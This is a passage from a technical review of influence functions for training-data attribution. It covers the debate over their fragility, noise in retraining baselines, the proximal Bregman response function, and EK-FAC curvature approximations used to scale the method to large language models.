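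The results on weight decay were mixed. Removing it lowered the correlation for LeNet and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but raised it for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18. Basu and colleagues claimed only that weight decay matters for certain networks and datasets, but some later accounts dropped this qualification. For example, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) cites the study as finding that strong regularization is needed. Basu and colleagues also used the same λ of 0.001 for every large classifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a network with a low correlation might have had a higher one with another value.

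Two later studies retested the effects of width and depth. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times per setting and found no significant effect of either. They attributed the difference to the earlier work's lack of repetition and statistical tests. But they calculated influence for only the last layer, and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer is close to fitting a logistic regression, which is a convex problem however many layers lie beneath it. Their experiment therefore removed most of the difficulty that depth was supposed to cause.

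They also questioned the role of curvature, since the largest curvature seemed to grow with network size while accuracy stayed the same. The evidence for this is shaky because the paper's text reports a significant increase in curvature, while the caption of the corresponding plot reports no difference.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, ran a stronger test. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits and used the exact Hessian as well as several approximations. For each setting they retrained the network about 5,000 times, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the halves, known as the linear datamodeling score. The influence estimates became less accurate as depth increased from one layer to four and then eight. Increasing the width from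 32 to 128 units made little difference.

Averaging over 50 seeds removes much of the randomness in retraining, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect of depth. But the networks were tiny, and Hong and colleagues warn that results may differ for larger models and other designs.

Epifano and colleagues agreed with the original finding for larger networks. They compared a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, repeating each experiment ten times. Only the small network on MNIST showed a significant correlation between the estimates and retraining, and the estimates became sharply less accurate as the number of weights grew. The evidence that single-example estimates match retraining poorly in large classifiers has therefore held up better than the claims about width and weight decay.

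### Rankings that change easily

An estimate can be accurate and still be unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, three years before Basu and colleagues' study. They trained the last layer of Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs of roses and sunflowers, leaving the other layers frozen. They then looked for imperceptible changes to a test photograph that would keep the predicted label the same but change which training images had the most influence.

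Such changes are easy to find because only the query gradient in the influence score depends on the query's pixels. An attacker can compute the rest of the score once, then calculate how changing each pixel would affect it. Ghorbani and colleagues shifted each pixel of the query by the same small amount, up or down, whichever would lower the combined score of the three most influential training images.

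Across 200 test photographs, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after the attack. The scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the model became more confident in its correct label, sunflower, but the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses. Random noise changed the scores much less, although their rank correlation with the original scores still fell to about 0.8.

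Ghorbani and colleagues cautioned that such a result doesn't prove an interpretation method is broken. The two photographs look alike to a person, but the network may process them differently, and the scores could be correct for both. Nobody retrained a model to check whether they were. The experiment still shows that someone who controls the query can change the explanation without changing the prediction. This matters if, for example, a company has to justify a decision by citing the data behind it.

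Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, kept the query the same and changed the training run. They trained pairs of small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images. The two networks in a pair differed only in their initial weights, the order of the data or the batch size. For each of 200 queries, they computed every training image's influence score with both networks and compared the results. They did the same for leave-one-out retraining from the initial weights and for the plain dot product of gradients, which is the influence score without the inverse Hessian. The table shows the average agreement within pairs. The last column gives the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings, which would be about 10% by chance.

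| Method | Spearman, different initial weights | Spearman, different data order | Spearman, different batch size | Top-tenth overlap, different initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.116 | 18.8% |
| Influence function | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.010 | 26.1% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.664 | 0.774 | 0.704 | 59.1% |

Influence scores from one network barely predicted the full ranking in another. The top of the ranking was somewhat more consistent than chance, which helps the method slightly if someone wants only the most influential examples. Solver error can't explain the instability, because Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian, but they did notice that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot.

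Averaging scores over 20 networks didn't make influence functions consistent. The Spearman correlation between two such averages was −0.004 for influence functions, while for the dot product it rose to 0.749. A few networks with nearly flat directions could have produced scores large enough to dominate the averages, but the study didn't establish the cause.

A stable method can still be inaccurate. A method that ranked training images by how much their pixels resembled the query's would give identical results for every network and reveal nothing about any of them. Nguyen and colleagues found that another simple measure, the cosine of the angle between two gradients, varied much less than the actual effects of retraining, and warned against trusting it for that reason. Estimates for two networks with different initial weights may also disagree because the networks learned from different examples.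 That disagreement is a problem for someone who wants to know which data matter in general, but not necessarily for someone trying to explain one model.

The concern that influence estimates are unstable has not been resolved. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that an adversary can systematically tamper with the scores even for logistic regression on features from an image network. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) sought guarantees that small changes in the training data would not reverse the order of two examples. In a deep network, a straightforward analysis could guarantee this for 0% of pairs. The analysis failed to prove that any pair was stable, which is weaker than showing that every pair would swap.

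### Doubts about retraining

In the same table, leave-one-out retraining, the standard for judging influence functions, was about as unstable as the influence functions themselves. This is a problem for the critics because if removing an image has unrelated effects under different initial weights, the image's "true" effect depends on chance.

Basu and colleagues had already met this problem on ImageNet. As a check, they trained their original model for two more epochs without removing any photographs. One query's loss fell by 0.679 and the other's rose by 0.066. The fall must have been for the fox, whose loss had been 2.634, because the lizard's was only 0.081 and a loss can't go below zero. The rise, though smaller, nearly doubled the lizard's loss. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million would probably have a far smaller effect than the extra training did.

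As Koh and Liang had argued, a shift of this kind is harmless if it is the same in every retrained model. But if the shift varies from run to run, for example because each run sees the data in a different order, even a small variation could drown out the effect of one photograph. Basu and colleagues saw high variability among their retraining results, but they didn't report repeating the extra training on all the data to measure how much of that variability was noise. The correlations below 0.15 are therefore weak evidence against the formula, since even a perfect estimate might have scored badly.

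This did not obviously result from one badly trained model. The average length of its gradient, which would be near zero at a minimum, was 20.18, but a standard pretrained ResNet-50 had a similar value, 15.89.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the noise directly, on datasets small enough to remove every training image in turn. One had 150 images of three handwritten digits. They trained ten networks from different initial weights with each image and ten without it, and saved five late versions of each network. They then tested whether the average effect of removing an image differed from zero. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The average p-value was 0.331 for the handwritten digits and 0.692 for 500 images from CIFAR-10.

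Their test probably understates the noise, because it treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 versions with 50 as independent. They found a consistent effect for some pairs of training and test images, and recommended trusting attribution only for those pairs. Different initial weights caused more variation than different batches did. Larger networks were also noisier, so the correlations in Basu and colleagues' table may fall as networks grow partly because the reference gets worse along with the estimate.

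Epifano and colleagues went further and suggested that the validation procedure may itself cause the apparent fragility. One of their two main objections was to Spearman correlation, which was about 0.85 both for a network whose estimates closely followed the actual effects and for another whose estimates deviated widely from them. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why so many estimates got low scores, only how a bad estimate could get a high one. ResNet-50's Pearson correlations were also low.

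Epifano and colleagues have a stronger objection to warm-start retraining. They tracked the query's loss during retraining and found that it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They took the jump as a sign that the network had left its original minimum, the only one the formula describes. Basu and colleagues had found that warm starts and training from scratch gave similar weights and correlations, but Epifano and colleagues doubted that this would hold for large models and datasets.

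Epifano and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that explanations from influence functions are inaccurate. This goes too far, because Hong and colleagues later found an effect of depth after averaging out much of the noise. A flawed test also can't show that the explanations are accurate.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* responds to Basu and colleagues with a similar but narrower claim. It argues that a low correlation should be expected when training is very noisy, because one example only slightly changes the range of possible models, and detecting that change takes many retrained models. But Nguyen and colleagues averaged over 50 versions of each network and still found no correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining, although even 50 may be too few.

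*IMU* (2025), a paper on making models forget training data, still cites the 2020 conclusion that influence estimates are often brittle and unreliable, though it notes that later work has defended them. Sindlinger and colleagues still list sensitivity to the randomness of retraining among the reasons to doubt influence functions for language models.

But researchers now interpret the disagreement with retraining differently. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) says a "major methodological lesson" of recent work is to separate the quantity one wants to know from the approximation used to estimate it. Basu and colleagues had assumed that this quantity was the result of leave-one-out retraining. In 2022 other researchers split the gap between influence estimates and retraining results into five parts, and argued that in deep networks the formula estimates a different quantity.

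## What the estimates measure in a deep network

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) separated the causes of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. They began with cold-start retraining, modified the procedure one step at a time until it became the influence formula, and measured how much each step changed the result.

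Each of the five steps introduces a difference. Bae and colleagues called the first three differences "gaps" and the last two "errors". In their view, the gaps arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining, and only the errors make it a poor estimate of what it does estimate.

### From retraining to the formula in five steps

The first step replaces retraining from scratch (a cold start) with retraining from the already trained weights (a warm start). In a deep network, the two can end in different minima because these networks often have more weights than training examples. The resulting difference is called the warm-start gap.

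The second step adds the penalty that damping implies, (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖², where θₛ are the trained weights. Warm-start retraining ends closer to the trained model with this penalty than without it, and the difference between the two results is the proximity gap. Bae and colleagues note that, for a quadratic loss, this penalty acts much like stopping after a limited number of steps. A damped estimate therefore resembles the effect of brief further training.

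The third step deals with unfinished training. Suppose the model that learns a single number from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 stopped training at 3 instead of continuing to the mean, 4. Warm-start retraining without the 10 moves the weight from 3 to 2.5, a shift of −0.5. But further training on all five numbers would have moved it to 4, so the actual effect of removing the 10 is −1.5. The result for the number 4 is even more misleading, because retraining without it moves the weight from 3 to 4, but removing it has no effect, since training on all five numbers would also have ended at 4.

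Bae and colleagues regard this effect of longer training as a nuisance and remove it by replacing the training loss with a similar function for which the current weights are already optimal. The change this makes to the result is called the non-convergence gap.

The last two steps introduce approximations. Linearization error comes from treating the response to removing an example as linear, and solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product inexactly. The distance between the result of cold-start retraining and the influence estimate is at most the sum of the five differences.

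### The proximal Bregman response function

The function that replaces the training loss in the third step defines what Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. The PBRF is the change in a trained model when one example counts for more or less, while penalties hold the model's other predictions and its weights close to what they were. To find it, one minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

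Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training input xᵢ, and θₛ denotes the weights when training stopped, whether or not it had converged. The second term changes how much example z counts, and ε = −1/n again corresponds to removing it. The third term is the penalty that damping implies.

The first term is an average of Bregman divergences, which measure how far each prediction has moved. The loss on one example can be plotted as a curve over the network's possible outputs. The Bregman divergence is the height of this curve at the new output above the tangent at the old output. The usual losses are convex in the output (though not in the weights), so the curve never dips below its tangent and the divergence is never negative. It is zero when the output stays the same.

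For the squared-error loss ½(y − t)², the correct answer t cancels, and the divergence is half the squared difference between the new output and the old one. If a model predicted 3 when the answer was 10, moving the prediction to either 4 or 2 gives a divergence of 0.5. For a classifier, the divergence has the same effect as training on the model's own earlier probabilities instead of the true labels. If the model gave "dog" a probability of 70%, moving away from 70% in either direction increases the divergence, even if the photograph does show a dog.

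When ε is zero, every term is zero at θₛ, so the parameters stay there however early training stopped. In the example where training stopped at 3, removing the 10 without damping gives a PBRF shift of −1.75 and an influence estimate of −1.4. Both are much closer to the −1.5 shift that removal causes than to the misleading −0.5 from warm-start retraining.

The influence formula follows from the PBRF by the same kind of first-order argument as before. Let the weights shift by a small amount Δ. The outputs for training input xᵢ then change by about JᵢΔ, where the matrix Jᵢ, called the Jacobian, lists how fast each output changes with each weight. A Bregman divergence is flat at the old output, so close to it the divergence is about half the curvature times the square of the change. With Cᵢ for the curvature of the loss in the outputs, that is ½(JᵢΔ)ᵀCᵢ(JᵢΔ). Averaging over the training set gives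 ½ΔᵀGΔ, where

G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ.

The loss on z changes by about ∇L(z, θₛ)ᵀΔ. Leaving out constants, the function to minimize becomes

½ΔᵀGΔ + ε ∇L(z, θₛ)ᵀΔ + (λ/2)‖Δ‖².

Its slope is zero where (G + λI)Δ = −ε ∇L(z, θₛ), so

Δ ≈ −ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ).

This formula replaces H in the original with G + λI, and the true minimum with the actual final weights. When the loss is convex in the outputs, the Gauss-Newton Hessian G has no negative curvature, because for any direction v the product vᵀGv is an average of nonnegative terms (Jᵢv)ᵀCᵢ(Jᵢv). Any positive λ then makes G + λI invertible.

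The ordinary Hessian contains a second part, the slope of the loss in the outputs multiplied by the curvature of the outputs in the weights. This part can be negative, but it drops out of the PBRF because a Bregman divergence has zero slope at the old output. Bae and colleagues show that the damped Gauss-Newton formula is exactly the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0, provided the outputs vary smoothly enough with the weights. Their derivation does not need the classical assumptions that training has converged and that H has an inverse.

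### An example with two weights

The new derivation is sound, but the PBRF can be very different from what someone asking about training data wants to know. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. The first training point has the loss ½(a − 1)², and the second has the loss ½(b − 1)². Training moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The table shows what happens when the second point is absent.

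| Procedure | Weights without the second point |
|---|---|
| Cold start | (1, 0) |
| Warm start | (1, 1) |
| PBRF | (1, 1) |
| Influence function | (1, 1) |

In a cold start b begins at 0, in a warm start it begins at 1, and nothing moves it in either case. The PBRF stays at (1, 1), since any move away would increase the penalties. The influence function predicts no change because the model fits the second point perfectly. That point's gradient is therefore zero, and so is its influence score for every query, even though the point is the only reason that b equals 1.

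Neither a better solver nor higher-order approximations would help. If the second point had only a thousandth of its original weight, the loss would still be lowest at b = 1. Every value of b becomes equally good only when that weight is exactly zero. The derivative at full weight is correct, but it contains no information about what happens at zero weight.

Stopping training early produces a nonzero score that is still far too small. If training ends at (0.9, 0.9), the undamped formula estimates that removing the second point would lower b from 0.9 to 0.8, whereas retraining from scratch without that point would leave b at 0. The estimate depends on the example's gradient when training stopped, which can be very small if the model fit the example long before.

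*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that scores computed only at the final weights miss how an example shaped the model's updates throughout training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024), Wei, Padhi and colleagues distinguish an example's contribution to training from the final model's sensitivity to it. In the two-weight model, the second point's contribution is large, but the final model's sensitivity to it is zero.

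Real datasets are rarely this extreme, because many examples contain similar information and networks seldom fit any of them perfectly. But the problem can arise wherever a model learned something from one example, or a small group, that training on the rest of the data would not undo. It doesn't depend on the network's depth or on bad luck in training.

### How large the differences were

Bae and colleagues ran the whole sequence of procedures on models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer. For each model, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The cold starts used the original initial weights, repeated the original data order, then continued for half as long again. Retraining from the trained weights lasted half as long as the original training.

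The next table shows how far, on average, the model's outputs on the training data moved at each of the five steps. The outputs are on different scales, so the sizes can be compared only within a row. The fully connected network had two hidden layers and classified small pictures of clothing. AlexNet is an older image classifier, and the autoencoder compresses images and then reconstructs them.

| Model | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
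|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected network | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.40 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

In every deep network, the three gaps together were far larger than the two errors. The two-layer transformer language model had the largest errors, which were about a twentieth of the total size of its gaps.

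The warm-start gap was the largest component for three of the five networks. This weakens the defense of influence functions, because the two-weight example shows that the gap can hide the effect a user is looking for. But some of the gap probably reflects how easily any small disturbance alters a training run, regardless of which example was deleted. Distances are never negative, so chance differences between runs add to the average instead of canceling out.

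Bae and colleagues also compared the influence estimates with the measured changes in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Every column of this table except the last gives Pearson correlations.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
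| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, two unrelated lists have a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, so most of the figures for cold and warm starts are compatible with no relationship. The −0.55 deserves little weight because an appendix to the paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment. The correlations with the PBRF are much too high to be chance, though LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 suggests that a few large effects account for much of its Pearson correlation of 0.93. When Bae and colleagues used the ordinary Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton Hessian for fully connected networks on four datasets, the Pearson correlations with the PBRF were still between 0.85 and 0.98, so the Gauss-Newton Hessian didn't create the agreement.

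The contrast between the columns may exaggerate the difference between the targets. Chance affects the PBRF much less than ordinary retraining, because the PBRF's penalties keep the network close to its original trained state.

Another of their experiments is more informative about real training. They continued training each network twice, once on all the data and once without the chosen example, and used the difference between the two results to cancel the effect of longer training. Neither run included a Bregman term or a proximity penalty. The correlations with influence estimates, computed here with the ordinary Hessian, rose well above those for a single warm start:

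| Dataset | One warm start | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

(The first two datasets are small regression problems.) This result is probably the paper's best evidence for influence functions. It suggests that much of their apparent failure in warm-start tests came from comparing the retrained network with one that had trained for less time. It also shows that the estimates can predict something about training on the real loss, at least in small fully connected networks.

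In 2020, Basu and colleagues found that estimates became less accurate as networks grew wider and deeper. Bae and colleagues, however, found that linearization error fell as they widened a network from 16 to 8,192 units, in line with theory suggesting that very wide networks behave more linearly. They also varied the depth from 1 to 15 layers and saw no strong relationship between depth and any of the five components.

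These findings don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because the two studies measured different things. Basu and colleagues compared estimates with retraining, and linearization error is such a small part of their mismatch with retraining that reducing it would barely affect the comparison. Hong and colleagues, who later found that depth did reduce accuracy, also compared estimates with retraining. The Bae and Basu studies agree more closely on weight decay. All five components of the mismatch shrank as Bae and colleagues increased it, and Basu and colleagues had similarly found that more weight decay improved estimates on Iris.

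### Whether the PBRF is a good enough target

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions in neural networks aren't necessarily fragile, and that they give accurate answers to a different question from the one people assumed. As a defense of the method, the argument runs as follows:

1. In deep networks, influence estimates closely match the PBRF.
2. The PBRF serves the purposes for which people wanted influence functions.
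3. Influence functions are therefore a sound method for those purposes.

The experiments support the first premise for small networks, but the correlations of 0.98 are less impressive than they look. The formula is the derivative of the PBRF, so the two must agree when the change in an example's weight is small enough. The experiments show that removing one example is usually a small enough change and that the solver was accurate, but they can't show that the PBRF was the right quantity to estimate.

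Critics can therefore object that Bae and colleagues changed the target to fit the method. Their findings on damping strengthen the objection. Increasing damping reduces both linearization error and solver error but widens the proximity gap, so one can improve the match between the estimates and the PBRF by moving the PBRF further from retraining. In 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues still listed this shift away from leave-one-out retraining among the theoretical reasons why influence functions might not work well for language models.

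Changing the target isn't a mistake in itself. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing an example doesn't need a result that includes the effect of longer training. Leave-one-out retraining is also a noisy standard, and Sindlinger and colleagues add that it can miss the effects of groups of examples. The defense therefore depends on the second premise, and whether it is true depends on what the estimates are used for.

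The PBRF works fairly well for finding mislabeled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set, then ranked each image by its influence on itself. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking would uncover more than 80% of the mislabeled images, and influence functions did similarly well. Both did better than checking images at random, the only alternative tested.

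But finding mislabeled examples is weak evidence that the scores can explain predictions. A mislabeled image probably still has a large gradient when training stops, so a method could find it just by looking for examples that the network fits badly, without tracing any prediction to the training examples that influenced it. Wei and colleagues call the detection of mislabeled examples a proxy task for this reason. Bae and colleagues had themselves complained that such tests are too indirect to guide improvements to the method.

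A harder test is whether a predicted effect lasts as training continues. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) derives an upper limit on how far apart two training runs can drift after a slight change to the loss. This limit grows exponentially with the sum of the training step sizes.

In their experiments, the distance between runs did grow exponentially. They then tested how long influence scores stayed accurate for a BERT sentiment classifier and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Starting from a partly trained network, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example and continued training with and without that change. Both runs used the same batches in the same order, so that chance couldn't make them differ. They did this for 32 training examples, measured the effect on 16 test examples after every step,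 and repeated the experiment nine times.

For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell to about zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never high (it peaked at about 0.3 for the plain dot product of gradients), but it fell more slowly. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited number of further training steps, and that testing them against retraining from scratch is a mistake.

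Bae and colleagues compared two continued runs using nearly the same design and found agreement that lasted much longer, probably because their networks were small and had already trained for 1,000 passes through the data, so they had little left to learn. A small difference can grow more in a larger network that is still changing. The PBRF can't reveal this drift, because its penalties prevent the model from moving far. A close match with the PBRF is therefore poor evidence about how long a predicted effect will last in ordinary training.

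A short-lived effect can still be useful. To correct a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabeled them with the test example's correct label, and trained for up to 50 more steps. With BERT, this fixed many more errors than relabeling random examples whose label matched the wrong prediction, but with the ResNet the success rate was only 2% higher.

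Wei and colleagues proposed a target less closely tied to the formula, for people who download a finished model and can't rerun its training. The target is the difference that including an example makes to further training, averaged over random orderings of the data. On tables, images and text, gradient products without any Hessian matched this target well at first, then got worse as training continued. Influence functions were more stable, but to the researchers' surprise, they never matched it as closely as the gradient products did at their best. The near-perfect correlations with the PBRF thus seem to overstate how well influence functions predict the effects of further training.

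The second premise is weakest for people who want to know how a model would behave if it had trained on different data. Someone choosing the training set for a new model needs to know this, but the PBRF describes only small changes to an existing model. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a competing attribution method, found that estimates based on influence functions poorly predicted the outputs of neural networks retrained on random subsets of the data. People who want to credit the sources of a model's knowledge face the problem in the two-weight example, where the only source of a lesson gets a score of zero.

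Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used the PBRF as their target and acknowledged this limitation. They expected the PBRF to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) or a reorganization of how the whole network represents its inputs. They checked their estimates against the PBRF but left open how well it captures the aspects of training they ultimately wanted to understand.

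The PBRF is nevertheless useful for designing faster ways to compute influence. When researchers could only check estimates against retraining, a low correlation could come from a bad solver, unfinished training or chance. They can compute the PBRF for a chosen example by running an ordinary optimizer from the trained weights, without training to convergence or adding strong weight decay. If a faster approximation disagrees with the PBRF, the error is probably in the approximation.

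## Curvature approximations that made large models feasible

Two computations made influence functions impractical for large language models. The first is the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which can take LiSSA thousands of steps for each query. The second is the gradient of every candidate training sequence. Computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much work as pretraining the model, and a simple implementation repeats that work for each new query.

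Before 2023, the largest networks anyone had used influence functions on were image models with 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion. They approximated the curvature using small matrices, which greatly reduced the computation needed for the inverse-Hessian-vector product, and they shared the computation of training gradients across many queries.

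### Two small matrices for each layer

The curvature approximation came from research on faster training. Martens and Grosse (2015) wanted an optimizer that used curvature, so they needed a curvature matrix they could invert. Their method, K-FAC, introduced in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, makes two simplifications.

K-FAC ignores any curvature that links the weights of different layers. This leaves one block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian for each layer, but the blocks are still far too big. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and would fill more than a petabyte.

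The other simplification relies on the form of the gradient within a layer. Call the layer's inputs a, and let d be the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. For one example, the gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is aᵢdⱼ. The layer's whole gradient therefore depends on only 8,192 numbers. Each entry of the curvature block is an average, over the data, of the product of two such gradients. (For this purpose the slopes d come from outputs sampled from the model's own predictions, not from the training labels.) K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

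average of (aᵢaₖ)(dⱼdₗ) ≈ (average of aᵢaₖ) × (average of dⱼdₗ).

The averages of aᵢaₖ form a 4,096 by 4,096 activation matrix A, and the averages of dⱼdₗ form a gradient matrix S of the same size. Multiplying every entry of A by every entry of S gives their Kronecker product, A ⊗ S, which approximates the full block. Together, A and S have 33.6 million entries and take up about 134 megabytes.

The factors also make the block much easier to invert, because the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To multiply a gradient by this inverse, one arranges the gradient as a matrix V and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹. Inverting the two factors takes about 10¹¹ operations, compared with roughly 5 × 10²¹ for the full block. The inversion happens once per model, and each query then needs only a few matrix multiplications.

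K-FAC's approximation is exact if a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output slopes, but often they are not. For example, if a single weight's input and output slope are both 2 on half the data and 0 on the rest, the true curvature is the average of their squared product, which is 16 on the first half and 0 on the second, giving 8. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared slope, also 2, and gets 4.

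### Correcting and damping the eigenvalues

Each eigenvector of a curvature matrix is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S combines one eigenvector of A with one of S, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, if A has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and S has eigenvalues 2 and 1, the four products are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of A ⊗ S divides its components along the four eigenvectors by these numbers.

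In 2018, George and colleagues proposed keeping K-FAC's directions but measuring the curvature along each one by averaging the squared gradient in that direction. This is the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used. For the single weight above, it gives the correct value of 8. It does not correct the directions, which may differ from those of the true block.

Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of its mean eigenvalue. In the tiny layer the mean is 3.75, so the damping is 0.375. If the measured eigenvalues happen to equal the products, the gradient components change as follows:

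| Eigenvalue | Damped eigenvalue | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.375 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 4.375 | 0.25 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 2.375 | 0.5 | 0.421 |
| 1 | 1.375 | 1 | 0.727 |

A gradient with equal components in all four directions ends up pointing mostly along the flattest one, so an error in a small eigenvalue can matter a great deal. If the measured curvature in the last direction is 3 instead of 1, the damping rises to 0.425 and the multiplier falls to 0.292. K-FAC's multiplier of 0.727 would then be about two and a half times too large.

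Working with eigenvalues also makes damping easy. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out that adding a constant to the curvature breaks the Kronecker structure. In a Kronecker product of two small matrices like the tiny layer's, the largest eigenvalue times the smallest must equal the product of the middle two, as 8 × 1 equals 4 × 2. Damping changes these products to 11.5 and 10.4, so no pair of small matrices can produce the damped eigenvalues. EK-FAC stores every eigenvalue separately, so it can add the constant to each.

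Language models complicate the curvature estimate because a layer processes every token (a word or part of a word) in a sequence. The gradient for a sequence of 512 tokens is a sum of 512 terms. The curvature would be 512 times that of one token if the terms were unrelated, and 512² times if they were identical. The actual curvature is between these values and varies by direction. Grosse and colleagues computed the directions as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using the summed gradients. This gives the right curvature along each chosen direction, though the directions may be wrong.

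For a square layer, EK-FAC needs extra storage three times the size of the layer's weights, and for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, it needs 5.25 times. Grosse and colleagues saved memory on their largest models by dividing each layer's curvature into smaller blocks, which ignores some of the links within a layer as well.

### Checking the shortcut

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the PBRF because repeated retraining would have taken too much compute. They used small networks trained on regression data, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, for which they could compute the PBRF accurately. For each query, they scored 500 random training examples and calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores and the PBRF. They repeated this for five queries on a language model with 810 million weights, using a long optimizer run to approximate the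 PBRF.

EK-FAC and LiSSA both matched the PBRF better than the plain dot product of gradients did on every task. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster over ten queries, even including the time to fit the curvature. Its speed advantage grows with more queries, since LiSSA has to be rerun for each one.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA, but not that either method predicts the results of retraining. The language model test used only five queries and compared the results with a reference that was itself approximate. A sample of 500 random sequences would rarely include any of the most influential ones in a large corpus, so the test provides little information about the top of the ranking, the part people usually read. The models with 6.4, 22 and 52 billion weights were not tested this way.

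Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, made a similar comparison on a language model with about 1.6 million analyzed weights. Their reference was the influence score computed with conjugate gradients. They scored 500 candidates for each of ten queries:

| Method | Spearman correlation with conjugate gradients | Setup time | Time per query |
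|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | – | none | 914 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP weights only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |

At these speeds, EK-FAC saves time over conjugate gradients from the fifth query onward. Its correlation of 0.612 measures agreement with another way of computing influence, not with retraining. This figure may also understate EK-FAC's accuracy, because the correlation between LiSSA and conjugate gradients was only 0.518. Both are meant to solve the same equation, so the low correlation suggests that at least one was still far from the solution.

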